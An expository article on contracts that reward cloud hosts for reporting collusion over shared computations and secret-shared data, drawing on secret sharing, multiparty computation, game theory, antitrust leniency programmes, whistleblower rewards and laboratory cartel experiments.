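# Counter-collusion contracts that reward betraying a collusion attempt

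## Why hosts might collude, and why proposing it is risky

A counter-collusion contract pays the first host that reports a collusion attempt and fines the others. Hosts are firms that run a computation or store part of a secret for a client. The client signs the contract with two or more hosts when its safety depends on them not working together against it. This resembles an older practice in competition law, where authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses.

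### One task, two hosts

A company that sends a large computation to the cloud usually cannot check the answer without redoing the work. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, compared the costs of the available remedies. A host can attach a cryptographic proof that it computed correctly, but producing such a proof typically took between a thousand and a billion times as much computation as the task itself. Newcastle University's blog post on the same work, *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (Prologue)* (2017), estimates that proofs for a computation costing £500 a month would cost £500,000.

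A cheaper method is replication, in which the client gives the same task to several hosts and compares their answers. Dong and colleagues found that companies saved between 50% and 69% by moving their computing to Amazon's cloud, so one host costs 31% to 50% of what the company would spend on its own machines, and two cost 62% to 100%. A third would use up the saving in nearly every case, which is why the design with exactly two hosts matters.

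Two matching answers are weak evidence that the result is correct if the hosts have talked to each other. The hosts can agree on a plausible wrong answer, and each saves the cost of the computation. The client sees a match and pays both. Dong and colleagues assume that a trusted third party could recompute the task, but for a fee higher than the two hosts' combined pay, so the client asks for a recomputation only when something already looks wrong.

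### One secret, several shares

Clients also use secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares and gives one to each host. The secret stays safe unless enough hosts combine their shares. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gave the general form of the scheme, in which any *t* of the *n* shares recover the secret, while *t* − 1 shares leave every possible value equally likely.

For a threshold of two, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, the randomly chosen slope is 3, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The three shares are the heights of the line 5 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line, and its height at *x* = 0 is the secret. A host with only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because exactly one line connects its share to each possible secret from 0 to 16. Higher thresholds use curves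 of higher degree. In Shamir's own example, a company's cheque-signing machine accepts the cards of any three executives, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

Hosts can even work on a secret that none of them can see. In multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute on their combined secret inputs without showing them to each other. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, describe a drug company that wants predictions about a secret molecule from two servers, which two independent cloud providers might run. In their small example, the secret is 5, and the servers hold shares of 201 and 60. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by 256, so the shares' sum, 261, becomes 5. To compute 3*x* + 2, one server triples its share and adds 2, which gives 93, and the other only triples its share,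 which gives 180. These add up to 273, which leaves the right answer, 17, and neither server has seen the 5 or the 17. To multiply two secrets, the servers must exchange messages, but these contain only masked values that look random.

The full system averaged less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. It treats the prediction model as public, though it can also keep the model's weights secret with more overhead. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up a similar two-server method for language models, which lets a user query a hosted model without revealing the prompt. An AI developer could also store one share of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, with each of two hosts. A thief who broke into only one host would get random digits.

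Two hosts that pool their shares can recover all the secret data. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on evaluating decision trees privately, treats the assumption that they won't as inherent to two-server protocols. Designers usually defend the assumption in a sentence or two. *P2RAG* (2026) repeats the claim from a 2011 Microsoft statement that collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal, or contrary to the firms' competing interests. *MORSE* (2024) argues, more interestingly, that a server that hands over its share also gives its rival evidence of a leak. The rival could then invoke data privacy law and take the offender's customers.

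That argument would make special contracts almost superfluous, but it fails because a host may have no proof of the collusion. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) considers a client who signs every share, so that a host who receives another host's signed share can prove the leak. But the leaking host can remove the signature first, and a judge would have to consider whether the client had supplied the share to frame an innocent host. Worse, the hosts can run MPC on their shares and learn only what they want to know about the secret. Neither then holds the other's share, so neither has proof.

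### What each kind of collusion leaves behind

Returning the same wrong answer and pooling shares are both collusion, but a wrong answer stays in the client's records. If the task always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who repeats it will see the error. Repeating the task does not by itself prove, however, that the hosts agreed to return the wrong answer. Dong and colleagues penalise accidental and deliberate faults alike, because evidence of intent is hard to collect.

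When hosts pool their shares, nothing that the client can inspect changes. Both hosts still store the same data and answer requests correctly, and they can go on using the secret for years. Dziembowski and colleagues conclude that the client cannot even determine that the collusion took place unless it can listen in on the hosts. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for blockchains, where participants can detect and punish active misbehaviour but often have no way to detect a leak. A designer also cannot block every way of colluding. Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, warn that hosts may collude over channels that nobody has foreseen. The harm is also harder to repair than a bad computation, which the client can rerun, because the client cannot make two firms forget a secret.

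An informer can therefore report a wrong answer with only a tip, because the client can pay to redo the computation and check it, but someone reporting pooled shares must also supply proof.

### Money, rationality and the prisoner's dilemma

A fine deters only if somebody can collect it. Counter-collusion designs therefore require each host to lock up a deposit in advance, which it loses if evidence shows that it broke the rules. Most designs put the deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, so neither the client nor the hosts can withhold a payment. In Dziembowski and colleagues' design, the hosts pay in first, the client then hands out the shares, and the program confiscates a host's deposit if it receives valid proof against that host before the agreed release date.

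Deposits work on hosts that care about money. Dong and colleagues model each cloud as a rational party, which considers all possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest payoff for itself. A malicious party may do harm even at its own expense. They consider the rational model more realistic because a cloud company is more likely to cut corners than to attack a client for no reason. This seems right for skipped computations. They also leave out money from third parties, such as a bribe from the client's competitor, and suggest a larger deposit where such money is involved. This omission matters more for stolen secrets, where selling to an outsider may be the whole motive.

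Rational parties can end up with a result that none of them wants, and the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out such a game on two colleagues in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. In a common version, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. If both confess, each serves five. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and each serves five years instead of one.

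Both suspects confessing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own choice, but both staying silent is not. A stricter concept, the sequential equilibrium, also rules out threats that a party would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Dong and colleagues use it to analyse three contracts: one that puts two hosts in the suspects' position, one that lets the hosts commit to colluding anyway, and one that pays a host to report the collusion.

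### Four ways to answer a proposal

*TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) models cloud providers that could jointly break the secure hardware guarding a system. In the model, staying out is always an equilibrium, because a provider that moves alone risks detection and gains nothing. Collusion therefore has to start with one provider, the ringleader, approaching another, the follower, who can respond in four ways.

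| The follower's choice | What becomes of the collusion | What the ringleader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It never starts | Nothing, though somebody now knows |
| Refuse and report | It never starts | A penalty |
| Accept and stay silent | It succeeds | The full gain |
| Accept and report | It starts, and the client learns of it | A penalty, often on stronger evidence |

In ordinary business, proposals to collude have failed because the other party refused and reported them. In a 1982 telephone call, Robert Crandall of American Airlines complained about fare wars to Howard Putnam, the head of Braniff Airways. According to PBS, Putnam asked whether he had a suggestion, and Crandall replied, "Raise your goddamn fares 20 percent. I'll raise mine the next morning." Putnam was recording the call, and the Justice Department brought a case against Crandall and his airline for attempted monopolization.

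A later case ended in a felony conviction. The Justice Department's October 2022 press release, *Executive Pleads Guilty to Criminal Attempted Monopolization*, describes how Nathan Zito, who ran a paving company in Montana, proposed that he and a competitor divide four states between them. He also offered $100,000 and suggested a sham transaction to hide the deal. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the competitor reported the plan to the government at the start, and the government then recorded calls between the two from March to October 2020. Zito faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

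Recorded calls were enough for those prosecutors, but when hosts collude by pooling secret shares, a follower may have to accept the proposal before it can get hard proof. Dziembowski and colleagues note that in their scheme a host that strictly follows the rules can never inform successfully, because the evidence is created only when somebody illegally reconstructs the secret.

If a contract rewards the honest host out of the cheater's deposit, the ringleader may also be trying to lure the follower into cheating to collect that reward. Dong and colleagues expect the follower to treat any invitation as a trap unless the ringleader can back it with an enforceable promise.

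### When a proposal pays

A ringleader's decision comes down to three quantities. Let *G* be the gain if the follower joins and stays silent, that is, the collusion gain *V* that each colluder earns, less any bribe to the follower. Let *L* be the loss if the follower reports, including the deposit, fines and lost customers. Let *p* be the probability of a report, whether or not the follower pretends to join first. Leaving quiet refusals aside for a moment, the follower joins silently with probability 1 − *p*, and the proposal is worth on average

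(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

This is positive when *G* is greater than *p* × (*G* + *L*), so proposing pays only if

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* = 1,000 and *L* = 250, the limit is 1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8, and a ringleader who sees a 50% chance of being reported still expects to gain 375. If *L* rises to 4,000, the limit drops to 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2, and at the same 50% chance the ringleader expects to lose 1,500.

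Quiet refusals do not change the limit, as long as they cost the ringleader nothing. Suppose 50% of followers would decline, 30% would join and 20% would report. Among those who join or report, the chance of a report is 0.4. With a loss of 250, the limit is 0.8 and the proposal is worth 300 − 50 = 250. With a loss of 4,000, the limit is 0.2 and the proposal is worth 300 − 800 = −500.

Shamis and colleagues arrive at the same inequality in another form. Collusion is worthwhile for a provider only if its share of the prize, divided by the sanction it faces, is at least as large as the odds of detection. They assume a 15% chance of detection, based on a 1991 estimate that a cartel has a 13% to 17% risk of being caught in any year. At that rate, the loss must be more than 5.6 times the gain to deter collusion. They meet this requirement because they estimate the loss at $135 billion per provider,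 a 7.5% fall in the market value of a $1.8 trillion company. At the same 15%, a host with only a $10 million deposit at stake would be deterred from colluding for gains of up to about $1.8 million.

The 15% is itself a high estimate for collusion over secrets. Shamis and colleagues argue that breaking into secure hardware leaves physical traces, which may make detection likelier than for a cartel, but pooling shares leaves no such traces. If nobody outside can notice the collusion and nobody inside reports it, *p* is zero, which is below the limit however large the deposit. Nearly all of *p* then has to come from the chance that the follower reports the collusion, which is the reason to pay informers.

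Several things can keep *p* too low to deter a proposal. If one owner controls enough hosts to reach the threshold, there is no follower to inform, and Dziembowski and colleagues set that case aside as impossible to secure. Colluders can also agree on penalties for anyone who informs, as Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Omertà*. The limit that *p* must exceed, *G* / (*G* + *L*), rises with the prize. At a loss of 4,000, it reaches 0.96 if the secret is worth 100,000 to the ringleader. The ringleader also chooses whom to approach, and when, so a high average rate of reporting is no protection if one host is known to keep quiet. A contract that stops collusion at the proposal must therefore keep *p* above the limit for every proposal a host could make, including one to the follower least likely to report it.

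## Immunity for the first cartel member to confess

Competition authorities rewarded confessions of collusion long before anyone wrote a counter-collusion contract. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices, share out customers or rig bids. Under a leniency programme, the first member to report the cartel escapes the penalties that the others face. The authorities want to raise the chance of a report, which also determines whether a host dares to propose collusion. Economists have worked out when the offer succeeds and when it helps the cartel instead.

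### How a US firm applies

The US Justice Department started the first such programme in 1978. According to Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, only about one firm a year applied, because prosecutors kept so much discretion that a firm could not tell what it would get for confessing. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that it was not yet investigating. It also extended immunity to the firm's cooperating directors and employees, and let a first applicant qualify in some cases after an investigation had begun. Applications rose to as many as three a month. Since 1994 individuals have been able to apply for immunity without their employer.

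The Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, sets out the current rules. A firm that discovers its own price-fixing first asks for a marker, which holds its place in the queue. To get one, it must identify itself, describe the general nature of the conduct, and name the industry precisely enough for the department to check that no other member came first. While the firm holds the marker, no other member of the conspiracy can get one. Once the firm provides enough information, it receives a conditional letter. It must then keep cooperating, and it normally receives the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions are over.

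Type A leniency is for firms that report before an investigation begins, if the Justice Department has not heard of the cartel from another source. The firm must report promptly after discovering the conduct, confess as a company, cooperate throughout, and do its best to repay the victims and improve its compliance programme. The 1993 policy required a firm to leave the cartel promptly but not to report it promptly, so a firm could quit quietly and decide later whether to confess. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, describe the reporting duty as part of the first revision since 1993.

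A firm that does not qualify for Type A leniency can still get Type B if it is the first to qualify, the department lacks evidence likely to convict it, and leniency would not be unfair to others. Its employees, however, are no longer guaranteed protection. Firms that come forward later get no leniency, although Spagnolo notes that US courts can reduce the fine of a firm that helps investigators. Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department adopted a single self-disclosure policy for its other divisions but did not change its antitrust policy.

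### What later applicants get in Europe

The European Commission followed with its *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996). A firm that confessed before an inquiry began could expect a cut of 75% to 100% in its fine. If an inquiry had begun but hadn't found enough to act on, the cut was 50% to 75%. A firm that gave only partial help could get 10% to 50%. The Commission decided the exact figure. In six years, 16 firms applied for immunity and three received it. In 2002 the Commission promised almost automatic full immunity to the first firm that reported a cartel it didn't know about, and it added a marker system with *Commission adopts revised Leniency Notice to reward companies that report cartels* (2006).

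The evidence a firm must supply to get immunity depends on what the Commission already knows. The first firm to report an unknown cartel has to supply enough for an investigation to start. If the Commission already has enough for an inspection, the firm must supply evidence that lets the Commission prove the infringement (EUbusiness, 2009). Among the other firms, the first to add significantly to the evidence gets 30% to 50% off its fine, the second gets 20% to 30%, and later ones get up to 20% (European Commission, *Leniency*).

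Spagnolo objects to fine reductions for firms that confess after the first. He argues that a leniency programme deters collusion by setting each member's interest against the group's, and that this conflict is strongest when one member receives the whole benefit. He would offer later reductions only when the first firm's evidence and ordinary detective work cannot secure a conviction. The Commission responds that, in practice, it often needs several confessions to prove a case.

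Britain has recently moved towards Spagnolo's position. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Cartels* (2025) announced that only the first firm to come forward before an investigation has guaranteed immunity from fines, criminal prosecution, director disqualification and exclusion from public contracts. The first firm to come forward after an investigation has begun can expect a discount of no more than about 75%. The authority also stopped requiring a confession at the outset, because businesses said that it discouraged them from applying, and now requires one only when a firm signs the leniency agreement.

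### Whether the ringleader may confess

The US rules exclude a firm that coerced another into the cartel and require that the applicant "clearly was not the leader or originator" of the scheme. Since 2002 the EU has denied immunity only to firms that coerced others.

Spagnolo argues for letting ringleaders apply for immunity. A firm that is unsure how prosecutors would see its role may not dare to apply, and if even the ringleader might confess, the other members cannot fully trust it. The ringleader also tends to know the most. In Kobayashi's 1992 model of plea bargaining, which Spagnolo summarises, the prosecutor convicts the other defendants most reliably by giving the most guilty one the best deal. However, a US jury may not believe a ringleader who testifies against its followers. A cartel could also give its leader a larger share of the profits, so that the leader would lose more by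 reporting.

Whether to exclude ringleaders is a harder choice for hosts. Excluding them stops a host from proposing collusion as a trap, but the follower then knows that the proposer has nothing to gain from a report, which makes the proposal easier to trust.

### A new reason to cheat

Each firm in a price-fixing cartel could earn more, for a while, by secretly undercutting the agreed price and taking the others' customers. No court will enforce the agreement, so the members have to deter cheating themselves, usually by threatening to go back to competing, which would end the cartel's profits for everyone. Spagnolo's central argument is that an authority can encourage members to betray the cartel with much smaller penalties than it would need to make joining one unprofitable. A firm that cheats will lose the cartel's future profits anyway, and if it confesses first, immunity also spares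 it the fine.

*On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) includes a model simple enough to work by hand with made-up figures. Two firms decide in every round whether to collude, and each earns 100 if both do. A firm that undercuts the other takes all 200, after which both compete without profit forever. If the authority catches them, each pays a fine of 350. Without a report, it catches them in 20% of rounds, so each firm's expected fine is 70 per round. Each round counts for 80% as much as the last, so a steady income is worth five times what it brings in a single round (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on add up to 5).

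A firm that stays loyal and silent can therefore expect 5 × (100 − 70) = 150. If it undercuts its partner and stays silent, it can expect 200 − 70 = 130, so without leniency it stays loyal. Reporting would be even worse, since the firm would pay the 350 for certain. But if the first firm to report gets full immunity, a firm that undercuts its partner and reports first keeps the whole 200. Both firms now do best by betraying the cartel, and each knows this about the other, so the cartel cannot last.

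Partial leniency may not be enough to make betrayal worthwhile. An 80% cut leaves the reporter with a fine of 70, the same amount a cheat who stays silent expects to pay. Betrayal pays more than the 150 from loyalty only if the cut exceeds about 86%, which leaves a fine of less than 50. The 1996 EU notice offered cuts of 75% to 100%, so a firm in this position could not have known whether to confess.

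The rule that only one firm gets immunity matters when each firm expects the other to report. A firm that waits pays 350, while a firm that also reports has an even chance of getting there first and paying nothing. Spagnolo adds that leniency makes loyalty riskier even for a firm that would prefer to stay in the cartel, because the firm loses more if it trusts a partner who then reports.

### Lower fines and stronger cases

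Immunity also makes collusion cheaper for any firm that expects to receive it. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models this drawback. In the model, an authority with a fixed budget divides its staff between opening investigations and proving collusion. Firms can agree either never to confess, or to confess as soon as an investigation opens, pay a reduced fine, and start colluding again afterwards.

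A reduced fine for confessing makes forming a cartel more attractive. But a confession also makes conviction certain, interrupts the collusion, and spares the authority the slow work of proving its case, so staff can investigate other industries. Motta and Polo find that these benefits outweigh the lost fines when the authority lacks the resources to prevent cartels by investigation alone. An authority with ample resources should offer no leniency, while one with very few proves cases so rarely that firms have no reason to confess.

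They conclude that leniency should cover firms already under investigation, and that a programme limited to earlier confessions would have no effect. The limited programme fails in their model because a firm that leaves the cartel cannot be convicted for its earlier part in it, so it has no need for immunity. Spagnolo calls this assumption unrealistic. When he and Rey allowed for fines on firms that had left, immunity for confessing before an investigation did destabilise cartels.

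Even without that assumption, Chen and Rey find late leniency worthwhile when investigations seldom succeed without a confession. The drawback is that members can keep colluding until they hear they are under investigation. The British authority cited this "wait and see" approach when it tightened its leniency terms.

### Colluding and reporting by turns

An authority could go further than immunity and pay the first reporter. Suppose it pays 280, or 80% of the other firm's fine. Silent collusion then fails in the two-firm example, because a traitor would collect 200 + 280 = 480. But the firms can instead fix prices and report themselves in every round, taking turns to be first.

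Each round, one firm pays 350 and the other receives 280. The pair loses 70, an average of 35 per firm, which is half the expected fine of 70 per firm under silent collusion. Each firm keeps an average of 65 a round instead of 30. The routine is also stable, because continuing it is worth 5 × 65 = 325, while a firm that undercut its partner would get only 200 − 35 = 165.

In Chen and Rey's model, this routine becomes cheaper than silence when the first reporter's benefit, as a share of the fine, exceeds 2 × (1 − the chance of detection). Full immunity is a benefit of 1, and anything higher includes a cash reward. At a 20% chance of detection the threshold is 1.6, and the reward of 280 brings the benefit to 1.8. The table gives the profit per firm per round that a cartel needs to survive, with the other figures as before.

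| What the first reporter gets | Cartels collapse if each firm earns less than |
|---|---|
| No leniency | 93 |
| Full immunity | 117 |
| Immunity and a reward of 117 (a third of the fine) | 156 |
| Immunity and a reward of 280 (80% of the fine) | 47 |

A moderate reward thus deters collusion more than immunity does, but an excessive one deters it less than offering no leniency. At these figures, the best reward is a third of the fine, because any larger reward would make taking turns to report easier for cartel members to sustain than silence.

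The optimal reward rises as the chance of detection falls. With no chance of detection, immunity is useless because a firm that stays silent risks no fine, but a reward of two thirds of the fine would still break cartels in which each firm earns less than 78. Hosts that pool shares of a secret are in nearly this position, since their client has hardly any way to detect the pooling. A contract that only forgave the informer would therefore give it no reason to confess.

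Spagnolo is more optimistic about large rewards. In his model, with high enough fines, a reward financed from the other members' fines could deter every cartel without any inspections. He keeps the reward below the sum of those fines so that a cartel cannot make money by taking turns to report. The reward of 280 in the example meets that condition. The firms never profit from the authority, but reporting costs them less than the fines they would otherwise risk, which is enough to make the reward scheme fail. The authority is protected when the net loss per report is large compared with the cartel's profit. With a reward of 117, the pair loses 233 a round, or about 117 each, which is more than the 100 that each earns.

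Chen and Rey also show why the authority should not offer immunity to both firms. If both got it, reporting every round would cost them nothing, and the authority would then do best to offer no leniency at all.

In the model, trying to prevent the routine by denying leniency to repeat offenders brings back the cartel that immunity had prevented. Suppose the authority grants full immunity only once per industry. The firms collude and report in the first round, at an average cost of 175 each. After that, neither can gain by reporting, so silent collusion, worth 150 from the next round on, is safe again. Each firm expects 100 − 175 + 0.8 × 150 = 45 from the whole plan, against 200 − 175 = 25 from cheating in the first round.

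All of this depends on the firms being able to resume colluding immediately after a report. Chen and Rey acknowledge that an authority would normally watch an exposed industry for a time, and find that closer supervision makes higher rewards safe. They also cite the lawyer Wouter Wils, who doubts that executives would take turns confessing if someone went to prison each time. A client can be stricter still, because it can dismiss both hosts after the first report.

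### How moderate leniency can enforce an illegal deal

Buccirossi and Spagnolo, in work that Spagnolo summarises, found a different danger, which is that leniency can help enforce illegal exchanges that happen only once. Someone who pays a bribe has no contract to rely on, so the official can take the money and do nothing. Leniency can solve this problem for the briber by making the threat to report the official credible.

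Suppose a contractor bribes an official for a public contract worth 100 to it. The fine for bribery is 200 and the chance of detection is 20%, so the expected fine is 40. Without leniency, a contractor that paid the bribe but did not get the contract would have to pay the full 200 to report the official, so the official can ignore the threat. If an informer's fine falls by 90%, reporting costs only 20, which is less than the expected fine, so the cheated contractor would report. A contractor that got the contract would still keep quiet, because reporting would also mean losing it. The official therefore awards the contract as promised, and the leniency programme has made the bribe enforceable.

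If the reward is 150, the contractor would rather collect it than keep a contract worth 100 minus an expected fine of 40, so it would report even an official who kept the bargain. The official therefore can't trust a promise of silence and has good reason to refuse the bribe.

Something similar can happen in bid-rigging. Spagnolo explains that authorities in the EU and the US must rerun an auction if they learn that the bidders rigged it. A ring member that undercuts the others and then reports them therefore loses the contract it has just won. Reporting then doesn't help a member betray the ring, but members can still use it to punish someone who cheats.

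### Damages and charges that immunity does not cover

A competition authority can waive its own fine, but it cannot always protect the firm from customers' lawsuits. In the US, a cartel's customers can sue for three times their losses, and until 2004 even a leniency recipient could be liable for the losses of other members' customers. A law passed that year limits the recipient's liability to the actual losses on its own sales, plus costs and interest. Spagnolo would exempt the first reporter from this liability and from the duty to repay victims, since both make reporting less attractive.

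British and EU officials disagree on whether the first cartel member to confess should be exempt from all private damages. According to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority has asked the government for this exemption because it fears that large claims often outweigh the saving on the fine. Maria Jaspers, the European Commission's cartel chief, opposes it, arguing that victims would lose redress and that later applicants, whose evidence the Commission often needs, would lose interest in applying. She also thinks existing incentives are enough, and Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns* reports that applications to the Commission are recovering after years of decline.

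Such liability weakens the offer less if a loyal member risks it too. Suppose that each firm in the earlier example owes its customers 60 after any conviction. The reporter pays this for certain, which lowers the value of betrayal from 200 to 140. The loyal firm has a 20% chance of paying it in each round, which over time also comes to 60, so the value of loyalty falls from 150 to 90 and the firm still reports. Now suppose instead that the 60 is the penalty for a bribe that only the firm's own confession would reveal. Betrayal is again worth 140, but loyalty is still worth 150, so the firm stays silent.

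Luz and Spagnolo (2017), in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing*, study cartels that also bribe officials, as firms that rig bids for public contracts often do. A firm that confesses to the competition authority will probably have to disclose the bribes, and other prosecutors can then use that information against it. Luz and Spagnolo warn that this risk may even stabilise the cartel by giving its members a credible threat against one another.

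They propose a "one-stop point", a single office where firms and individuals could report several crimes at once and receive leniency for all of them. They think leniency is unlikely to work against corrupt cartels unless it also covers criminal charges against individuals. If it does not, rewards for whistleblowers who took no part in the crime may be more effective. A client's contract with its hosts has the same limit, because it can return an informer's deposit but cannot stop a prosecution.

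### Paying informers in cash

Cartel participants can receive leniency, but most cash rewards are for people who did not take part. Foley & Lardner's *Understanding the Risk vs. Reward* explains that a separate US reward pilot for corporate crime excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the offence. Motta and Polo considered rewards for colluding firms generally unfeasible politically. The US has nevertheless rewarded such firms indirectly for years through a policy called Amnesty Plus. A firm already in trouble over one cartel can report another, receiving immunity for the newly reported cartel and a reduced fine for the old one.

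In July 2025 the Justice Department (2025) announced rewards of up to 30% of the criminal fine for individuals who report antitrust crimes. The crime has to affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property, although Arnold & Porter expects officials to interpret this requirement broadly (*Check Is in the Mail*, 2026). The first award, in January 2026, was $1 million for information that led EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used vehicles, to accept a fine of $3.28 million (Justice Department, *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*). Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) quotes an official who described a "frenzy" of new reports since the programme began.

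A Justice Department official told Koenig (2026), in *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says*, that the rewards complement leniency for companies. The rules support this, because a company qualifies for Type A leniency only if the department has heard of the cartel from nobody else. An employee who collects a reward can therefore make the employer lose its automatic immunity, which gives the employer a reason to confess quickly. In a model by Aubert, Kovacic and Rey, which Spagnolo describes, each employee who knows of a cartel is also another person the firm must pay to keep quiet. They acknowledge that a colluding firm might keep staff on too long to limit the number of people who know, and that employees might report harmless cooperation in the hope of a reward.

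Other countries pay informers too. The British authority offers up to £250,000. South Korea began in 2002 with a ceiling of about $20,000, which attracted no reports, and had raised it to about $1 million by 2005. Spagnolo thought even $1 million was too little, because informers often lose their careers and friends. Rewards are far larger under the US False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government and gives successful whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In 2003 they received about $350 million of the $1.5 billion recovered.

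Informers usually have to wait for these payments because the authority must first win the case and collect the money. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a reward programme for fraud informers that makes an up-front payment when a tip leads to criminal charges, and called it the first of its kind.

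## What experiments and cartel cases show

In theory, a firm betrays its partners when it earns more by informing on them than by staying loyal. Economists have tested this in laboratory experiments with volunteers, where they can observe every cartel that forms, and against the records of real cartels, which cover only those that authorities caught.

### A price-fixing game with rewards

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008; final version 2012) reports the fullest laboratory test. One of the four experimenters, Spagnolo, had already argued for rewards on theoretical grounds. The 390 volunteers, in Stockholm and Rome, played in anonymous pairs. Each player ran a firm and chose a price from 0 to 12 in every round. Each earned 100 points if both charged 3, the competitive price, and 180 if both charged 9. If one charged 7 and the other 9, the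 first earned 296 and the second earned 20. Players took home about €25 on average.

At the start of a round, each player could ask to discuss prices. If both asked, they had 30 seconds to agree on a non-binding price, and from then on they counted as a cartel. Each player then set a price and could secretly report the cartel before seeing the partner's price. Once the prices were revealed, either player could still report it. If neither did, the computer had a 10% chance of catching the cartel. Partners had an 85% chance of staying together for the next round.

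Each player faced one of four sets of rules. The first made price-fixing legal. The second fined each member of an exposed cartel 200, even if one had reported it. The third added leniency: a lone reporter paid nothing and the partner paid 200, while two simultaneous reporters paid 100 each. The fourth also gave the lone reporter the partner's 200, which equals the extra profit from two and a half rounds of colluding.

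| | No law | Fines | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattached pairs that formed a cartel, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Pairs in a cartel, average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines more than halved the rate at which pairs formed cartels, and leniency cut it by a further two fifths. The effect of leniency varied by city. In Rome, 71% of players under fines asked to talk when they first met a partner, compared with 22% under leniency. In Stockholm the figures were 66% and 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

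### Why leniency steadied the survivors

Leniency left average prices no lower than having no law at all, because the remaining cartels charged more. Part of the gap in cartel prices in the table arises because a betrayal under leniency usually ended the cartel at once, so the price war that followed did not lower the cartel average. The average price in newly formed cartels, which avoids this problem, was still 6.7 under leniency and 7.0 under fines, compared with 5.9 with no law.

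Under fines alone, players discouraged cheating on the cartel by reporting partners who undercut them. Of the players who were undercut, 29% reported, paying the full fine of 200 themselves so that the cheat would have to pay it too. When the experimenters removed the option to report, the average cartel price in Rome fell from 5.0 to 3.6. In another variant, players never met the same partner twice, so punishing a cheat could bring them no later benefit, but 32% of those cheated still punished the cheat.

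Under leniency, the deterrent was that partners seldom formed a new cartel once one of them had informed, and prices stayed low. A player who betrayed a cartel that had held for at least a round went on to earn about 119 points per round, compared with almost 160 under fines. Players seem to have foreseen this, since they broke agreements less often under leniency (37%) than with no law (56%).

### What the reward changed

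With rewards, players broke 78% of agreements and reported 118 of 120 cartels in the round in which they formed. They reported one more in the next round, and the last pair colluded for seven more rounds until their match ended. Average prices fell below the level without any law only under this set of rules. In theory, partners could have sustained a price of 9 under all four sets of rules, so the reward tempted players to betray their partners even though staying loyal could still be rational.

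These figures also give a rough estimate of the risk to a ringleader who meant to stay loyal. If the two partners decided independently, a 118 in 120 chance that at least one would report means that each had about an 87% chance of reporting. Proposing collusion to one such partner is worthwhile only if the gain from success is nearly seven times the loss from being reported.

However, players asked to talk about forming a cartel more often with rewards than with leniency (48% against 38%). Pairs formed a cartel that kept its price high for at least the first round 1.7% of the time with rewards and 5.3% with leniency. Players seem to have asked to talk mostly to lure the partner into a cartel, undercut the agreed price and collect the reward. Bigoni and colleagues think such traps are implausible outside the laboratory, but hosts could have the same motive if the informer's reward comes out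 of the other host's deposit.

By Chen and Rey's rule, the reward was also large enough for partners to profit from taking turns to report. The fine passed from one player to the other, so taking turns would have cost the pair nothing, but no pair tried it. However, the players could discuss only prices, and the experimenters concede that freer conversation might change the result.

In another variant, with 32 players in Rome, the ringleader could not get leniency. Pairs formed cartels as often as before but charged higher prices. The experimenters treat this result as preliminary because excluding the ringleader from a cartel of two leaves only one member who can report safely, so there is no race to report first. A contract with exactly two hosts would have the same weakness if it excluded the ringleader.

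### Other laboratories

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, tested a more competitive market in Amsterdam. Their 52 groups of three stayed together for at least 20 rounds, and the member with the lowest price got all the customers. Under leniency, the first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid all of it. Groups formed cartels in 47% of rounds when they could talk without risking a fine, 27% when talking risked a fine and 13% when leniency was also available. As many players wanted to collude with leniency as with fines alone, but a cartel needed all three members to agree, and a single refusal blocked it more often under leniency.

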